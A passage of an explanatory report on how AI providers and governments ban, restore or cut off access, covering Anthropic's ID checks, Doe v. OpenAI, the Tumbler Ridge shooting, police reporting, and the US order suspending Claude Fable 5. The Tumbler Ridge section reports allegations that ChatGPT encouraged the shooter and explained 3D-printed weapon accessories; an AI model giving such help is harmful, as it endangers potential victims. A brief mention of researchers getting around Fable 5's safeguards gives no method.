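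Anthropic's guidance on bans after verification has become less specific. Diffchecker's *April 13 -> June 21 Anthropic ID Verification Updates*, a comparison of two versions of the help page, shows that both listed unsupported locations and users under 18 among the reasons for bans. A later version gives only repeated violations of the Usage Policy or the terms as examples. A user banned over her location would not find that reason there, although Anthropic's other help page still lists it.

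### Reports from holders of Russian passports

Russian citizens living outside Russia made the most troubling complaints about verification. In *Claude users say their accounts were banned after verification* (29 October 2026), the independent Russian news outlet Meduza described users who said Anthropic had banned them as soon as they uploaded a Russian passport. One lived on a four-year visa in New Zealand, where Claude is officially available. He used a paid account for work and personal projects, and said Anthropic had charged him for his subscription two days before the ban.

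People with Russian documents in Georgia and Armenia described similar experiences. The user in Georgia published a letter in which Anthropic's security team said that automated systems had found many "signals associated with your account that violate our Usage Policy" and that staff had then confirmed the finding. The team did not identify the signals or the rule in the letter. Another user said that his appeal had failed and that he could only export his conversations.

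Anthropic had not commented when Meduza published the article. Its published policy restricts access by location and does not mention citizenship. Tech Times UK's *Some Claude Users Face ID Checks and Selfie Scans* (2026) found no independently verified evidence that nationality alone caused the bans and noted that nobody had established whether the letter was authentic.

Anthropic might have an unpublished rule against Russian citizens, or its systems might treat a passport as evidence of where someone lives. Russia is not a supported country, and Meduza reported that the bans affected people abroad without a foreign residence permit. The man in New Zealand had a visa but was not a permanent resident, which fits the second explanation.

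Alternatively, the passports may have had little to do with the bans. Anthropic does not check everyone, so something else may already have flagged these users, such as connecting through a VPN, which can hide a user's location. Earlier in October, users in Russia and other unsupported regions who connected through VPNs had reported bans. Some people with Chinese passports passed the check even though China is also unsupported, which is evidence against a rule that bans anyone with a passport from an unsupported country. Testing these explanations would require knowing how many Russian passport holders passed, but people who pass rarely post about it.

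If the man in New Zealand was banned because of his location, he could appeal with his visa and a rental contract, but those documents are irrelevant if he was banned for something he typed. He can't work out which defence to prepare from a letter that refers only to the Usage Policy, since that policy covers both misuse and some breaches of the regional rules.

### Bans on whole organisations

When many people depend on one account, a ban can affect those who did nothing wrong. 新智元 quoted a developer whose team had used Claude to restructure its code. The team had set up more than ten projects in the service and accumulated over 10,000 lines of design notes and records. One Monday morning, nobody could log in. The developer sent Anthropic a business licence, proof of the team's work and a letter of appeal, and received a standard refusal without reasons. He said two weeks of work had been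 lost.

This is one person's account of his own case, and it omits whatever Anthropic knew about the team. It also doesn't make clear whether the members could export their data. Anthropic promises on its help page that people on its personal plans (Free, Pro, Max and Ultra) can export their data after a ban.

Companies that build on Claude through the API, the interface that lets other software use the model, face a related risk. The post on the developers' blog reported that Anthropic bases its warnings on the amount of prohibited activity across the entire API account, so a firm with 5,000 customers might receive a warning because of a handful of them. If Anthropic then closed the account, the other customers would also lose the product, and they would have no Anthropic account from which to appeal.

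Treating the organisation as one customer has advantages, because Anthropic often cannot see who is behind a request that arrives through another firm's software, and that firm is better placed to find the culprit. Without a warning, however, the whole organisation loses access before it has a chance to find and act against the person responsible.

Some bans on organisations are deliberate. The ownership rule in Anthropic's *Updating restrictions of sales to unsupported regions* bars firms controlled from China, which also cuts off every employee who uses such a firm's account.

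### Complaints about OpenAI

On 7 November 2026, some OpenAI users reported losing free API accounts, shared team accounts and Pro subscriptions that cost $200 a month. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Users Report Closures of Free API, Shared Team and Pro Accounts* (2026) described the reports as unverified. Most of the users said they had received no email beforehand and had learned of the closure from a message on the login screen. One developer said he could no longer access years of conversations and the personal details ChatGPT had saved.

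One user claimed to have had a Pro account for five years, but ChatGPT was not yet four years old. He may have been counting an earlier OpenAI account. The article did not say how many people were affected or include an explanation from the company, so the closures could have been mistakes, justified action against shared accounts, or both.

OpenAI's help page on deactivated accounts lists several possible reasons. The company may close an account if the owner shares it or its API keys inappropriately, which could explain why some teams have lost accounts. It may also temporarily suspend an account that someone seems to have broken into, or disable one whose owner has not completed an identity or age check. Users in Italy have 60 days to complete the age check, and an account disabled after that deadline stays disabled until they complete it. A locked-out user may therefore have lost the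 account permanently or may only need to submit a document.

OpenAI warns users about certain breaches and sets a deadline for changing their behavior. When it closes an account, it sends an email with an appeal link. Users who cannot open the email can fill in a web form, and those who never received it can contact support by chat. The form asks for a user ID and an organisation ID, which may be hard to find for users who can no longer log in.

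OpenAI's help page could also mislead users about what they did wrong. It lists "nudity and sexual content" among common violations, although the usage policy has no general ban on sexual content for adults. The page gives no figures for bans, appeals or successful appeals, so it can't be used to compare OpenAI's overturn rate with Anthropic's.

### What the bans prevent and what they cost Anthropic

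Some bans protect the public from serious harm. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 2026) describes operations the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. They involved hacking, influence campaigns, surveillance, fraud, biological misuse and conventional weapons. The report also covers illicit distillation, in which a developer trains a model on Claude's output without permission. Anthropic passed information to authorities and other companies where it thought this was appropriate.

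In cases like these, Anthropic has sound reasons to act without notice and to keep some details secret, since a fraudster who learned which signal exposed him could avoid it next time. Those reasons are weaker grounds for refusing to say which rule a user is suspected of breaking, because Anthropic can tell her it suspects fraud without revealing how it found out.

The September report cannot justify the 11.4 million bans as a whole, because Anthropic chose its most notable and novel cases for the report and stated that they were not typical misuse. The cases show that the company stops some dangerous people, but not what proportion of banned accounts belonged to such people.

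Enforcement can also cost Anthropic revenue. The company filed on 26 October 2026 to sell shares to the public. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Says Misuse Enforcement May Weigh on Revenue Growth* (2026) reported the filing's estimate that customers whose use broke the company's rules had accounted for 5% to 7% of revenue in the first nine months of the year. An amended filing a week later put total revenue for those months at $33.242 billion, so those customers accounted for about $1.7 billion to $2.3 billion.

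This gives Anthropic a financial reason to be careful about banning paying customers, but it is not a complete safeguard. Losing one $20 subscriber hardly matters to a company of that size, and free users bring in no subscription revenue. A large business customer, by contrast, can expect someone to look at its case.

The estimate is limited as evidence of wrongdoing because Anthropic itself decided which customers had broken its rules, and the total probably includes any it misjudged. The figure covers revenue earned before the company restricted or closed the accounts, and EconoTimes pointed out that it does not forecast how much business Anthropic will lose. The company expects the share to fall but warned that some customers may get around its safeguards or return through replacement accounts. Each replacement account can also be banned, so one person can account for several bans in the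 count.

Anthropic also disclosed that in August and September it had expanded its systems for detecting and restricting violations. The published statistics end in June, so they cover neither that expansion nor the bans that users reported in October. Going by its past schedule, the company should release the July to December figures in early 2027.

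## Doe v. OpenAI and the Tumbler Ridge shooting

Most complaints about account bans come from people who lost access, but in *Doe v. OpenAI*, filed in San Francisco on 9 April 2026, a woman sued OpenAI for giving a banned user his account back. She says that the man, her former boyfriend, went on using ChatGPT to stalk and harass her.

Almost everything publicly known about his account comes from her side. In Edelson PC's *Complaint* (2026), her lawyers acknowledged that she had no direct access to his conversations. They relied on documents he had sent her and on his emails with OpenAI, which he had blind-copied to her. The emails are fairly strong evidence of what OpenAI told him, but much of the rest is allegation.

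### A ban lifted after one day

According to the complaint, OpenAI told the man on 28 August 2025 that it was closing his account for "Mass Casualty Weapons" activity. He appealed immediately. Later that day OpenAI replied that it had carefully reviewed the account, was upholding the ban and would consider no further appeals. The next day it apologised and wrote that it had "incorrectly deactivated" his access.

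Doe's lawyers say an employee restored the user's account even though it contained a conversation titled "Violence list expansion". But by their own chronology, the conversation may not have existed when OpenAI lifted the ban in August. They know about the title from a screenshot the user sent on 25 September, almost four weeks later.

Another title in the screenshot, "Fetal suffocation calculation", sounds like a plan to kill but may refer to the man's theory that sleep apnea in pregnant women suffocates fetuses. He believed he had discovered a cure for sleep apnea, in which breathing repeatedly stops during sleep. The law professor Eugene Volokh guessed that the title referred to this theory after looking at the exhibits for The Volokh Conspiracy's *Court Orders OpenAI to Cut off (for 3 Weeks) ChatGPT Access*. The complaint supports his guess, since its list of the man's files includes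 a paper on the theory.

The weapons flag may therefore have been a mistake, but OpenAI's email to him called the closure of his account incorrect without mentioning the weapons finding. Doe's lawyers argue that his later arrest over bomb threats and an assault proved the original ban right, but those charges do not show that he had used ChatGPT to work on weapons. He had allegedly also been using it to write fake psychological reports about Doe. OpenAI's usage policy prohibited harassment, so the company had a separate ground for a ban even if the weapons finding was wrong. Within days of getting his account back, he complained to OpenAI that his paid subscription was still missing and included a link to one of the reports, which named Doe. OpenAI replied with advice about logging in.

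On 13 November Doe reported him to OpenAI and asked for a permanent ban. The support desk replied the next day that her report was "extremely serious and troubling" and that the company was reviewing it. She says she heard nothing more. Over the following weeks, by her account, he left her threatening voicemails, used ChatGPT to encode a death threat that he sent to her and her family, and texted her, "Who is going to kill you?"

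Police arrested him in January 2026, and he faced four felony counts. A court found him unfit to stand trial and committed him to a mental health facility, but the state failed to move him there from jail in time. On 8 April the court ordered his release.

Doe's lawyers contacted OpenAI the same day. Bloomberg Government's *ChatGPT Account of Alleged Stalker to Remain Blocked, Judge Says* (2026) reported that OpenAI said it suspended the account on 8 April, when it first learned of the situation. In Edelson PC's *Plaintiff Jane Doe's Ex Parte Application* (2026), her lawyers said OpenAI agreed to suspend it on 9 April. The one-day discrepancy hardly matters, because if the November emails are genuine, OpenAI had known about the alleged harassment for almost five months.

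### What the judge ordered

A spokesperson quoted by Hoodline (2026) said OpenAI had "identified and suspended relevant user accounts". Doe's lawyers did not trust the suspension to last, because OpenAI had already reversed one decision about the same man. They asked for a temporary restraining order, an emergency order that lasts until a judge can hold a fuller hearing. They wanted OpenAI to keep him off all its products, check for new accounts, tell Doe if he tried to return, alert the police, warn anyone else he had threatened, and hand over his chat logs.

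On 13 April Judge Harold Kahn ordered OpenAI to keep the account suspended until 6 May, when the court would consider a longer injunction. He also gave the company until 17 April to send copies of the man's chat logs to Doe's lawyers.

Kahn did not have to decide whether Doe's story was true. Under the California test that Doe's lawyers set out, a judge considers how likely the plaintiff is to win at trial and whether she would suffer more harm without an order than the defendant would suffer under one. A strong case on either point can make up for a weaker case on the other.

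OpenAI, the defendant, would lose almost nothing by leaving one account closed. The man who used the account was not a party to the case, so his loss had no obvious place in that comparison. OpenAI's lawyers had notice of the hearing and attended, but the court did not hear from him. The court still gave his private conversations to lawyers for the woman he had allegedly threatened. She had a pressing reason to want them because they might reveal what he was planning, but he could not object or ask the judge to limit what her lawyers saw.

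News outlets do not appear to have covered the hearing set for 6 May, so it is unclear whether the judge extended the order, let it lapse or left the matter to an agreement between Doe and OpenAI.

### Packingham and court-ordered bans

At the April hearing, OpenAI argued that the order might violate the man's right to free speech. It relied on *Packingham v. North Carolina* (2017), a Supreme Court case about a state law that made it a crime for registered sex offenders to use social networking sites open to children. North Carolina had convicted Lester Packingham over a Facebook post celebrating the dismissal of a traffic ticket. The Court struck the law down because it shut people out of some of the main places where they now speak and get news. A state could still pass narrower laws, such as a ban on using a website to contact a child.

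According to a summary by Volokh's research assistant, who attended the hearing, OpenAI argued that an order blocking the man from ChatGPT "for any purpose" was far too broad because he might use it simply to find information.

The comparison with *Packingham* is imperfect. North Carolina's law applied to thousands of people, including many who had finished their sentences, and covered a large number of websites. Kahn's order applied to one man and one company for about three weeks, and he could still use another company's chatbot. But Packingham got a trial before the state punished him. Kahn could also have narrowed the order by telling OpenAI to block only requests about Doe, although a determined user might have got around such a filter.

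Volokh agreed with OpenAI that the order raised serious First Amendment concerns. He wrote that OpenAI, as a private business, can choose to close an account without any constitutional problem, but if a judge requires it to, the government is restricting speech through the company. He cited *Bantam Books v. Sullivan* and *NRA v. Vullo*, two Supreme Court cases about officials accused of pressing private businesses to suppress speech or drop a speaker. He also asked whether a court could make Google close someone's Gmail account on the same grounds.

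Volokh thought an emergency order of this kind might still be justifiable, especially if a court had found that the person had committed a crime and was seriously unwell. The man in *Doe* met only part of that description. A court had found him unfit to stand trial, but according to Doe's lawyers it then dismissed the charges, so he was not convicted in that case.

Because of this distinction, the banned user had a constitutional argument for getting his account back on 14 April but not on 12 April, although it was locked on both dates. The court order also gave him protections that OpenAI's suspension lacked, including an end date, a public record and a judge independent of the company.

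A broader theory of free speech could help him challenge a court order but not a decision by OpenAI. Barthold (2026) argued in *AI + 1A*, a paper for the think tank TechFreedom, that the First Amendment protects what AI systems write, partly because Americans have a right to receive information whatever its source. If courts accept that, they would need a strong justification to order someone cut off from a chatbot. Barthold also argued that AI companies have a right to editorial control over how they train and restrict their models. A company might argue that this right extends to its choice of customers. If courts agreed, it would be harder for a legislature to force the company to take someone back.

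### Tumbler Ridge

After a shooting in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, OpenAI faced the opposite complaint, that closing an account was not enough. In June 2025 it closed the ChatGPT account of a local teenager over conversations about gun violence. According to Michigan Public (2026), families who later sued OpenAI said it had flagged the account for "gun violence activity and planning". The Associated Press (2026) reported that the company considered telling the police but did not. On 10 February 2026 the teenager, by then 18, killed eight people and then herself.

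OpenAI explained that it had found no credible and imminent plan, but later reporting has made that harder to assess. *How ChatGPT Advised the Tumbler Ridge Shooter* (Follman, 2026) quotes the chatbot as advising, "You can still be twisted." *Report alleges ChatGPT gave Tumbler Ridge advice on making 3D-printed weapons* (Joveski, 2026) describes allegations that the chatbot explained how to assemble and use 3D-printed weapon accessories in the months before the attack. OpenAI's reviewers could have seen those conversations if they took place before the ban, while any later conversations would mean the ban had failed to keep the shooter off ChatGPT.

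Judging the June decision fairly in hindsight would require knowing how many other accounts looked equally alarming to OpenAI's reviewers but belonged to people who never hurt anyone. Calling the police about a handful of accounts would have been a modest burden, but if there were thousands, the police would have had little chance of picking out the right one.

In a letter to Canada's AI minister on 26 February 2026, OpenAI said it had made its criteria for reporting users to the police more flexible, so that it could report a user who had not stated a target, a method or a time. It included this rule in a public notice in April. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote that he was "deeply sorry" the company had not alerted the police. British Columbia's premier, David Eby, called the apology necessary but "grossly insufficient", according to WFTV.

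The parents of a critically wounded girl sued OpenAI in March, and families filed seven suits in a federal court in San Francisco in April. Survivors filed 30 more at the start of September, The New York Times (2026) reported. In The Canadian Press' *Eby blames OpenAI for new Tumbler Ridge lawsuits* (2026), Eby said the new cases resulted from OpenAI walking away from mediation. British Columbia and a school district have also sued, according to The Boundary Sentinel's *B.C. sues OpenAI over alleged failure to warn police*.

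### When companies report users to the police

Reporting more users would also harm people who pose no danger. In September 2026, police in Florida arrested a woman who had written to Claude that she would attack the sheriff's office with a gun. Anthropic had detected the messages and contacted the authorities. She reportedly said she had been using Claude as a diary. The report led to a criminal charge, whereas an account ban would only have ended her access to the chatbot.

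US law leaves much of this decision to the companies. The Stored Communications Act, which governs when email and similar services may disclose customers' messages, permits disclosure to the authorities in an emergency but does not require it. Whether the Act covers chatbots is unsettled. Users therefore have to rely on what each company says it will do.

In *When Is Disclosing Private Conversations with AI to the State Justified?*, Cheon, Joo and colleagues (2026) compared those statements and drew up eight conditions for reporting a user without a police request, based partly on the rules for therapists, doctors and email providers. They considered some indispensable: the threatened harm must be serious, a person must review the case, and the company must tell users beforehand which facts count toward a report. The harm should normally also be imminent and the target identifiable, but they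 allowed a narrow exception for someone making concrete preparations, such as obtaining a weapon.

Three of the authors then applied the conditions that concern companies to 27 public documents from six US companies, collected in October 2026. All three agreed on 41 of the 48 judgments, and they settled the other seven by majority. The table gives their main findings.

| Company | When it may disclose a conversation without a request | States that a person decides | Names police or government as recipient |
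|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Imminent and credible risk of harm to others | Yes | Yes |
| Microsoft | Emergencies involving death or serious injury; crimes against the company, its staff or customers | No | Yes |
| Meta | Emergencies, fraud prevention, and protection of rights or property | No | Yes |
| Anthropic | Serious harm to a person or to property | No | Yes |
| Google | Protection of rights, property or safety | No | No |
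| xAI | Protection of rights, property or personal safety | No | No |

OpenAI does best, but only if its safety notice overrides its privacy policy, which also allows it to share personal information with governments to protect rights and property. None of the six states which of its documents prevails. None requires an identifiable target, lists the specific facts that would lead to a report, or promises to tell the user afterwards. A novelist drafting a murder scene, or someone describing a violent thought to get help with it, cannot find out in advance what would get them reported.

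Published policies can differ from what companies do. In the Florida case, Anthropic's staff reviewed the messages before the company contacted the authorities, although its documents do not promise human review. Human review may be its normal practice, but a user could not hold Anthropic to it.

Cheon and colleagues would generally reserve police reports for imminent threats against an identifiable target. In less certain cases, they would have companies warn users, restrict their accounts or direct them to counselling. Their approach would spare many harmless people a visit from the police, but also make account restrictions the usual response when a company is unsure. Restricting an account does little to protect the public if the person can carry out an attack without the chatbot. The researchers acknowledge this problem and therefore allow an exception for concrete preparations.

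### Why lawsuits encourage more bans

A company reviewing a ban can mistakenly keep out a harmless user, who may lose work and years of saved conversations, or restore a dangerous one, who may use the service to hurt other people. Stricter review keeps out more dangerous users but also more harmless ones, unless the company gets better at telling them apart.

The costs to the company are very unequal. A company that cared only about its own money would keep a ban in place if:

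chance the user is dangerous × cost of restoring a dangerous user > chance the user is harmless × cost of keeping out a harmless user

Suppose that restoring a dangerous user's account would cost OpenAI $10 million in damages. Keeping out a harmless subscriber who pays $20 a month might cost it $480, which is $240 in lost fees over a year plus the $240 maximum she could recover under its standard terms. OpenAI would then save money by upholding bans even if only about one banned user in 20,000 was dangerous. If it had to bear $5,000 in losses for each harmless person it kept out, such as lost work, the figure would be about one in 2,000. The $10 million and the $5,000 are invented, but OpenAI's liability is imbalanced in this way because the contract caps what the user can claim and does not bind an injured stranger.

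A very cautious rule about restoring accounts may be right when a company suspects someone of planning mass murder, because eight deaths outweigh a great many lost subscriptions. But the company barely considers what a harmless user loses, so it has little financial reason to pay for the careful review that would clear her. It may also apply the same caution to much less serious accusations.

Doe's lawsuit would add to this pressure by making the decision to lift a ban a ground for liability. One of her claims is negligent entrustment, which is used against people who lend a car to a driver they know is drunk. Her lawyers argue that OpenAI owed potential victims reasonable care in deciding whether to "provide, restore, or continue access". If courts accept that argument, granting an appeal could expose the company to a lawsuit, while rejecting one almost never would. This would make fair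 appeals harder, and companies could overturn a smaller proportion of bans even if their detection systems were no more accurate.

Doe's claim is still reasonable on the facts she alleges. She says OpenAI failed to follow up on a written warning that named the victim and the user and described what he was doing. Making a company liable for ignoring a warning that specific would give it a reason to read such warnings, without requiring it to treat every automated flag as proof of danger.

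The Tumbler Ridge cases could push companies to report more users, because the families sued OpenAI even though it had already banned the shooter, which suggests that a ban alone does not protect a provider. According to WFTV, one suit seeks an order requiring OpenAI to ban anyone whose account it has deactivated for violent misuse. Such an order might stop dangerous people from returning under new accounts, but unless it made an exception for mistaken deactivations, it would also permanently exclude people whom the detection system had flagged in error.

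Other lawsuits create similar incentives. In February 2026, the Superior Court of California's *Order Re* grouped 12 product liability cases over ChatGPT, several brought by relatives of users who had died. Companies worried about such claims could make their chatbots safer, but they could also shut out people who seem distressed, including some who rely on the service for support. Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Accused of Pushing Stalker’s Delusion Through ChatGPT* described further legal action, including a murder-suicide case and a Florida investigation into a gunman's alleged use of ChatGPT before a shooting at Florida State University.

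OpenAI disputes that it owes such duties. It asked a federal court to dismiss a suit over the Florida State shooting, arguing that it could not have known what the gunman planned and had no duty to warn, according to Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*. If OpenAI won on that point, companies would have less incentive to ban and report more people. But they also respond to the risk of losing, the cost of defending dozens of cases and the publicity, so they may become stricter before any appeals court decides what the law requires.

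Courts could choose a middle course. In *Tarasoff* (1976), California's Supreme Court held that a therapist whose patient poses a serious danger of violence to someone must take reasonable care to protect the intended victim. Cheon and colleagues mention a proposal by the legal scholar Lior to apply a narrow version of that duty to AI companies, case by case. Doe would have a strong claim under such a rule because she told OpenAI who was threatening her. The Tumbler Ridge families would have a harder case unless the conversations OpenAI reviewed in June 2025 pointed to particular victims.

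## The government-ordered shutdown of Claude Fable 5

In *Doe*, a judge ordered OpenAI to keep one man off ChatGPT. Two months later, an order from the US Commerce Department led Anthropic to switch off its two newest models for all customers worldwide, regardless of how they had used them.

### From release to restoration

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on 9 June 2026. Both used the same underlying model. Fable 5 had strong safeguards against misuse and was on general sale. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards, and Anthropic gave it only to a few trusted organisations for defensive cybersecurity.

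At 5:21 pm Eastern Time on Friday, 12 June, Anthropic received a letter from the Commerce Secretary, Howard Lutnick. According to its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the company had to stop all foreign nationals inside or outside the United States, including its own foreign employees, from using either model. Americans could lawfully have kept their access, but the order took effect immediately, and Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) says the company had "no reliable way to verify nationality in real-time". It had been checking identity documents since April, but only for some users. That night it disabled both models for everyone.

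The government acted after researchers at Amazon found a way around some of Fable 5's safeguards. The law professor Rozenshtein (2026) gives both sides' accounts in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*. David Sacks, the White House's former AI adviser, called the flaw grave and said Anthropic had refused to fix it or withdraw the model. Anthropic said the technique produced only minor results that other public models could match.

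The company's technical staff met Commerce officials on 15 June. On 26 June, Lutnick allowed a list of US organisations to use Mythos 5 again. Bove (2026), in *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*, reported that the list included more than 100 organisations, among them federal agencies. Commerce lifted the controls on both models on 30 June, and Anthropic restored Fable 5 worldwide the next day, after ordinary customers had been without it for about 18 days.

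### The legal authority

Export controls restrict which goods, software and technical information may leave a country. Lutnick used an "is informed" letter, which lets the Commerce Department privately tell one company that it needs a licence for a particular kind of transaction, effective immediately. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* noted that Commerce had often sent such letters to stop sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to specific buyers in China. The letter to Anthropic covered every "foreign person" anywhere, which includes anyone who is neither a US citizen nor a lawful permanent resident.

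Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* examined the two provisions cited in the letter. One is a regulation on military-intelligence uses in a defined set of countries, including Russia, China and Venezuela. The other is a statute that allows interim controls on emerging technology essential to national security. The regulation fits the order badly because the order covered people with no obvious connection to military intelligence in those countries, and the letter did not explain which intelligence uses the models made possible.

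It is also doubtful that using an AI model counts as an export. Export law covers sending a controlled item abroad and "deemed exports", which are releases of technology or source code to foreigners inside the United States. But a Fable 5 customer only sends prompts and receives text, while the weights (the numbers that make up the model) stay on Anthropic's servers. Harvard Law Review pointed out that Commerce had treated cloud computing as a service outside these rules and had said in 2016 that potential access to technology is not a release.

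Commerce could reply that foreign rivals can copy much of a model's ability by training their own models on its answers. The same regulations weaken that reply, because their definition of a deemed export excludes object code, the version of a program that a computer runs. Handing over object code does not count as a release, even though a skilled engineer can sometimes reconstruct the original program from it.

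Rozenshtein considered a narrower theory more promising. The regulations define technology as information necessary to develop or use a controlled item, so an answer that helped someone build a hacking tool might qualify. This theory would justify blocking dangerous answers. To justify blocking every answer, including recipes and translations, the government would have to show that Anthropic's filters could not separate dangerous answers from harmless ones, which was the point in dispute. The House of Representatives had passed a bill in January to extend export controls to remote access, which suggests that existing law did not clearly cover it.

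Rozenshtein called the authority plausible, while the Harvard essay called it novel and uncertain. The order's legal basis looks weakest for foreigners living in the United States. Nothing crossed a border when they used the model, so the government could rely only on the deemed-export rule.

### Who had notice, reasons or an appeal

Anthropic had some informal warning. An official told Axios' *Scoop* (2026) that the administration had tried and failed to get the company to pause the release. The official also said the model had to stay locked down until the government had strengthened its own defences, perhaps within weeks. This reason was separate from the flaw in the safeguards, and Anthropic could do little about the government's defences.

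The letter gave neither reason. It explained how to apply for a licence, threatened criminal and civil penalties, and kept the restrictions in force "until further notice", according to News Times' *Lutnick’s letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026), a syndicated Bloomberg report. Anthropic said the government had given it only verbal evidence of the flaw.

Four members of Congress, two from each party, wrote to Lutnick on 18 June. In their letter, *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (2026), they asked what facts supported the order, whether Anthropic had received those facts and a chance to remedy the problem, what would persuade Commerce to lift the restrictions, and who would decide. They also asked whether Commerce had skipped the consultation and public notice that the interim-controls statute requires. Officials would normally have answered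 most of these questions before imposing a penalty, or in the document that imposed it.

Anthropic's customers learned of the order from the company after it had taken effect, and could not read the letter until Bloomberg published it on 16 June. Anthropic's appeal form could not help them because it covers the company's own bans, and Anthropic had no power to overrule Commerce.

Unlike people whom a provider bans on its own initiative, these customers could sue the government, because it had clearly acted. Legion LegalTech, a US company that makes software for lawyers and employs Canadian developers in Canada, sued on 23 June. MLex's *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US* (2026) quoted Legion's claim to a "contractual right and license" to use Fable 5. Legion argued that the order went beyond the export statute and asked the court to cancel the order.

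Such a lawsuit faces serious obstacles. The Export Control Reform Act exempts decisions made under it from the Administrative Procedure Act, the usual basis for challenging a federal agency. A challenger has to rely on narrower arguments, such as that officials exceeded their powers or violated the Constitution. The Supreme Court has held that foreign citizens outside US territory have no constitutional rights, so the people the order targeted were among the least able to contest it. Commerce lifted the order a week after Legion sued, which gave the company most of what it wanted but left the legal question open.

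Centre Law Group's *Two Export-Control Readings of the Fable 5 Suspension* reasoned that if officials believed foreigners could obtain dangerous hacking abilities, the cautious course was to stop access at once and examine the technical merits afterwards. A public consultation would have told attackers that a flaw existed while they could still exploit it. But this justifies only a delay in giving the public reasons, and does not explain why the government could not show Anthropic written evidence or set a date for reviewing the order. Anthropic accepted that the government should be able to block unsafe models, under a process that was "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts".

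### What customers lost

Most of the documented disruption was people going back to slightly older models. The Next Web reported that developers testing Fable 5 returned to OpenAI's GPT-5.5 or Anthropic's earlier Opus models, a significant downgrade for coding-heavy work. Cosmic, which makes software for managing website content, wrote in *Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back* that AI agents running on Fable 5 had moved automatically to Opus 4.8. They stayed there after 1 July unless a customer switched them back.

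Switching automatically to a replacement model can also cause problems. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, a law firm's guide for businesses, warned that the replacement might need new checks under a company's internal policies, promises to clients or industry rules. For example, a bank that had approved one model for reviewing loan documents could not assume that its approval covered another. Gartner, a research firm, advised companies to pause any work that could not tolerate lower quality or different safety behavior.

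Legion described much greater harm. According to The Star's *Anthropic customer sues US over losing access to Fable AI model* (2026), the company called its losses "immediate, irreparable and existential" and said it could never recover the ground it lost while the model was unavailable. But a company seeking an emergency order must show irreparable harm, so Legion had good reason to describe its position in the strongest terms. Anthropic had also cut off Legion's competitors, so Legion could have lost ground only to firms whose products didn't rely on Fable 5.

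Subscribers lost money on a smaller scale. Anthropic had planned to include Fable 5 in its paid plans at no extra cost until 22 June, but the order ended that offer after three days. TweakTown's *Anthropic brings Fable 5 back, but customers get fewer free days* reported that when the model returned, subscribers could spend up to half their weekly usage limit on it until 7 July and then had to buy credits. They got about ten days of included access instead of two weeks.

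Tech Jacks Solutions (2026), citing Forbes, reported that Anthropic offered partial refunds to people who upgraded between 9 and 14 June if they cancelled by 20 June. Anthropic's consumer terms probably did not require the refunds, since the subscriptions continued and the older models still worked. The deadline fell ten days before anyone announced that Fable 5 was coming back, so customers had to decide whether to leave without that information.

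These 18 days are weak evidence about how much people depend on AI. Customers had been using Fable 5 for three days, too short a time for most of them to have rebuilt their work around it, and all of Anthropic's other models stayed available. Nearly everyone could replace Fable 5 easily, so it was not an essential service. Gizmodo, citing the Financial Times, reported that even after Fable 5 returned, its adoption levelled off because businesses found that cheaper models did most of what they needed.

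The cut-off probably mattered more to the organisations that had Mythos 5. Anthropic described it as better than any other model at finding and exploiting software flaws, so a hospital network or power company using it for defence had no equal substitute. Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) reported that losing the model had stunted the cyber capabilities of allies around the world. But the organisations using Mythos 5 had also had this version for only three days, so they lost a new advantage more than an established defence.

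An order covering all of one company's models, or the best models of every US company at once, would be a fairer test of dependence. The freelance translator could manage without Fable 5 by switching to Opus 4.8. Losing Claude entirely that June, along with her saved conversations and working setup, would have been much worse for her. Under Commerce's reading of the law, the order could have covered more than the newest models, if Commerce could show that the others posed a similar risk.

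### Reactions in Europe, Britain and Canada

The order made no exception for allies. Britain's government-run AI Security Institute had helped test Fable 5's safeguards before the release, yet British users lost access along with everyone else. Dean Ball, who had briefly worked on AI policy in the Trump administration, was astonished that a government willing to sell advanced chips to China would bar Britain from the best American models. Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models*, quoted him calling the order "simply cartoonish".

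The European Commission warned that the controls "should not be discriminatory", according to HEAL Security's *U.S. Commerce Dept Imposes Export Controls on Anthropic’s Claude Mythos 5*. The partial return of Mythos 5 on 26 June did discriminate, in that US organisations regained access first. Their foreign employees could use it too, so a French engineer at a listed American company regained access before a French company did. At the end of June, Anthropic was still discussing its international partners' access with the government.

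*Data dive* (Adshead, 2026) described a wave of measures in the EU and Britain to support home-grown technology as the US demonstrated its AI "kill switch". The shutdown probably strengthened existing plans rather than producing new ones, because governments can rarely prepare an industrial policy in under three weeks. By October the EU and Canada were also looking to work together to increase their bargaining power and find alternatives to American AI.

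In *Washington Could Defuse Europe's "Kill Switch" Fears*, an article for the think tank CEPA, Reiners (2026) argued that the fear was overblown. He thought the administration had reacted hastily to a reported flaw with the only tool it had, and that if it wanted to coerce its allies, it could do so without damaging some of America's most profitable companies. He proposed that Washington reassure Europeans by guaranteeing their access to American technology.

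He is probably right about the motive. The government restored access within weeks, and Rozenshtein observed that it had its own reason to settle quickly, because a long ban could shake confidence in the whole US AI industry. But a European hospital that builds its records system on an American model has to plan for losing that model, whatever the reason. The June order showed that one letter could cut off access in an evening, even when the US government had no dispute with the people affected.

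A guarantee would help if it were hard to withdraw. But one administration's promise would bind the next only weakly, and any realistic guarantee would include an exception for national security, the ground for the June order. Europe has not obtained even a weak promise. Reiners recounted that Roberto Viola, the EU's most senior digital policy official, went to Washington with such guarantees as his main request and returned without them. Leaders had discussed a "trusted partners" scheme at the G7 summit in June, but Reiners wrote that US controls on the most advanced models had since tightened.

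Europeans can also protect themselves by running models with downloadable weights on their own computers, where no foreign government can switch them off remotely. Many of the best are Chinese. Reiners worried that their low cost and independence from Washington would prove irresistible just as Europe was recognising the security risks of Chinese technology.

### Earlier cut-offs under sanctions

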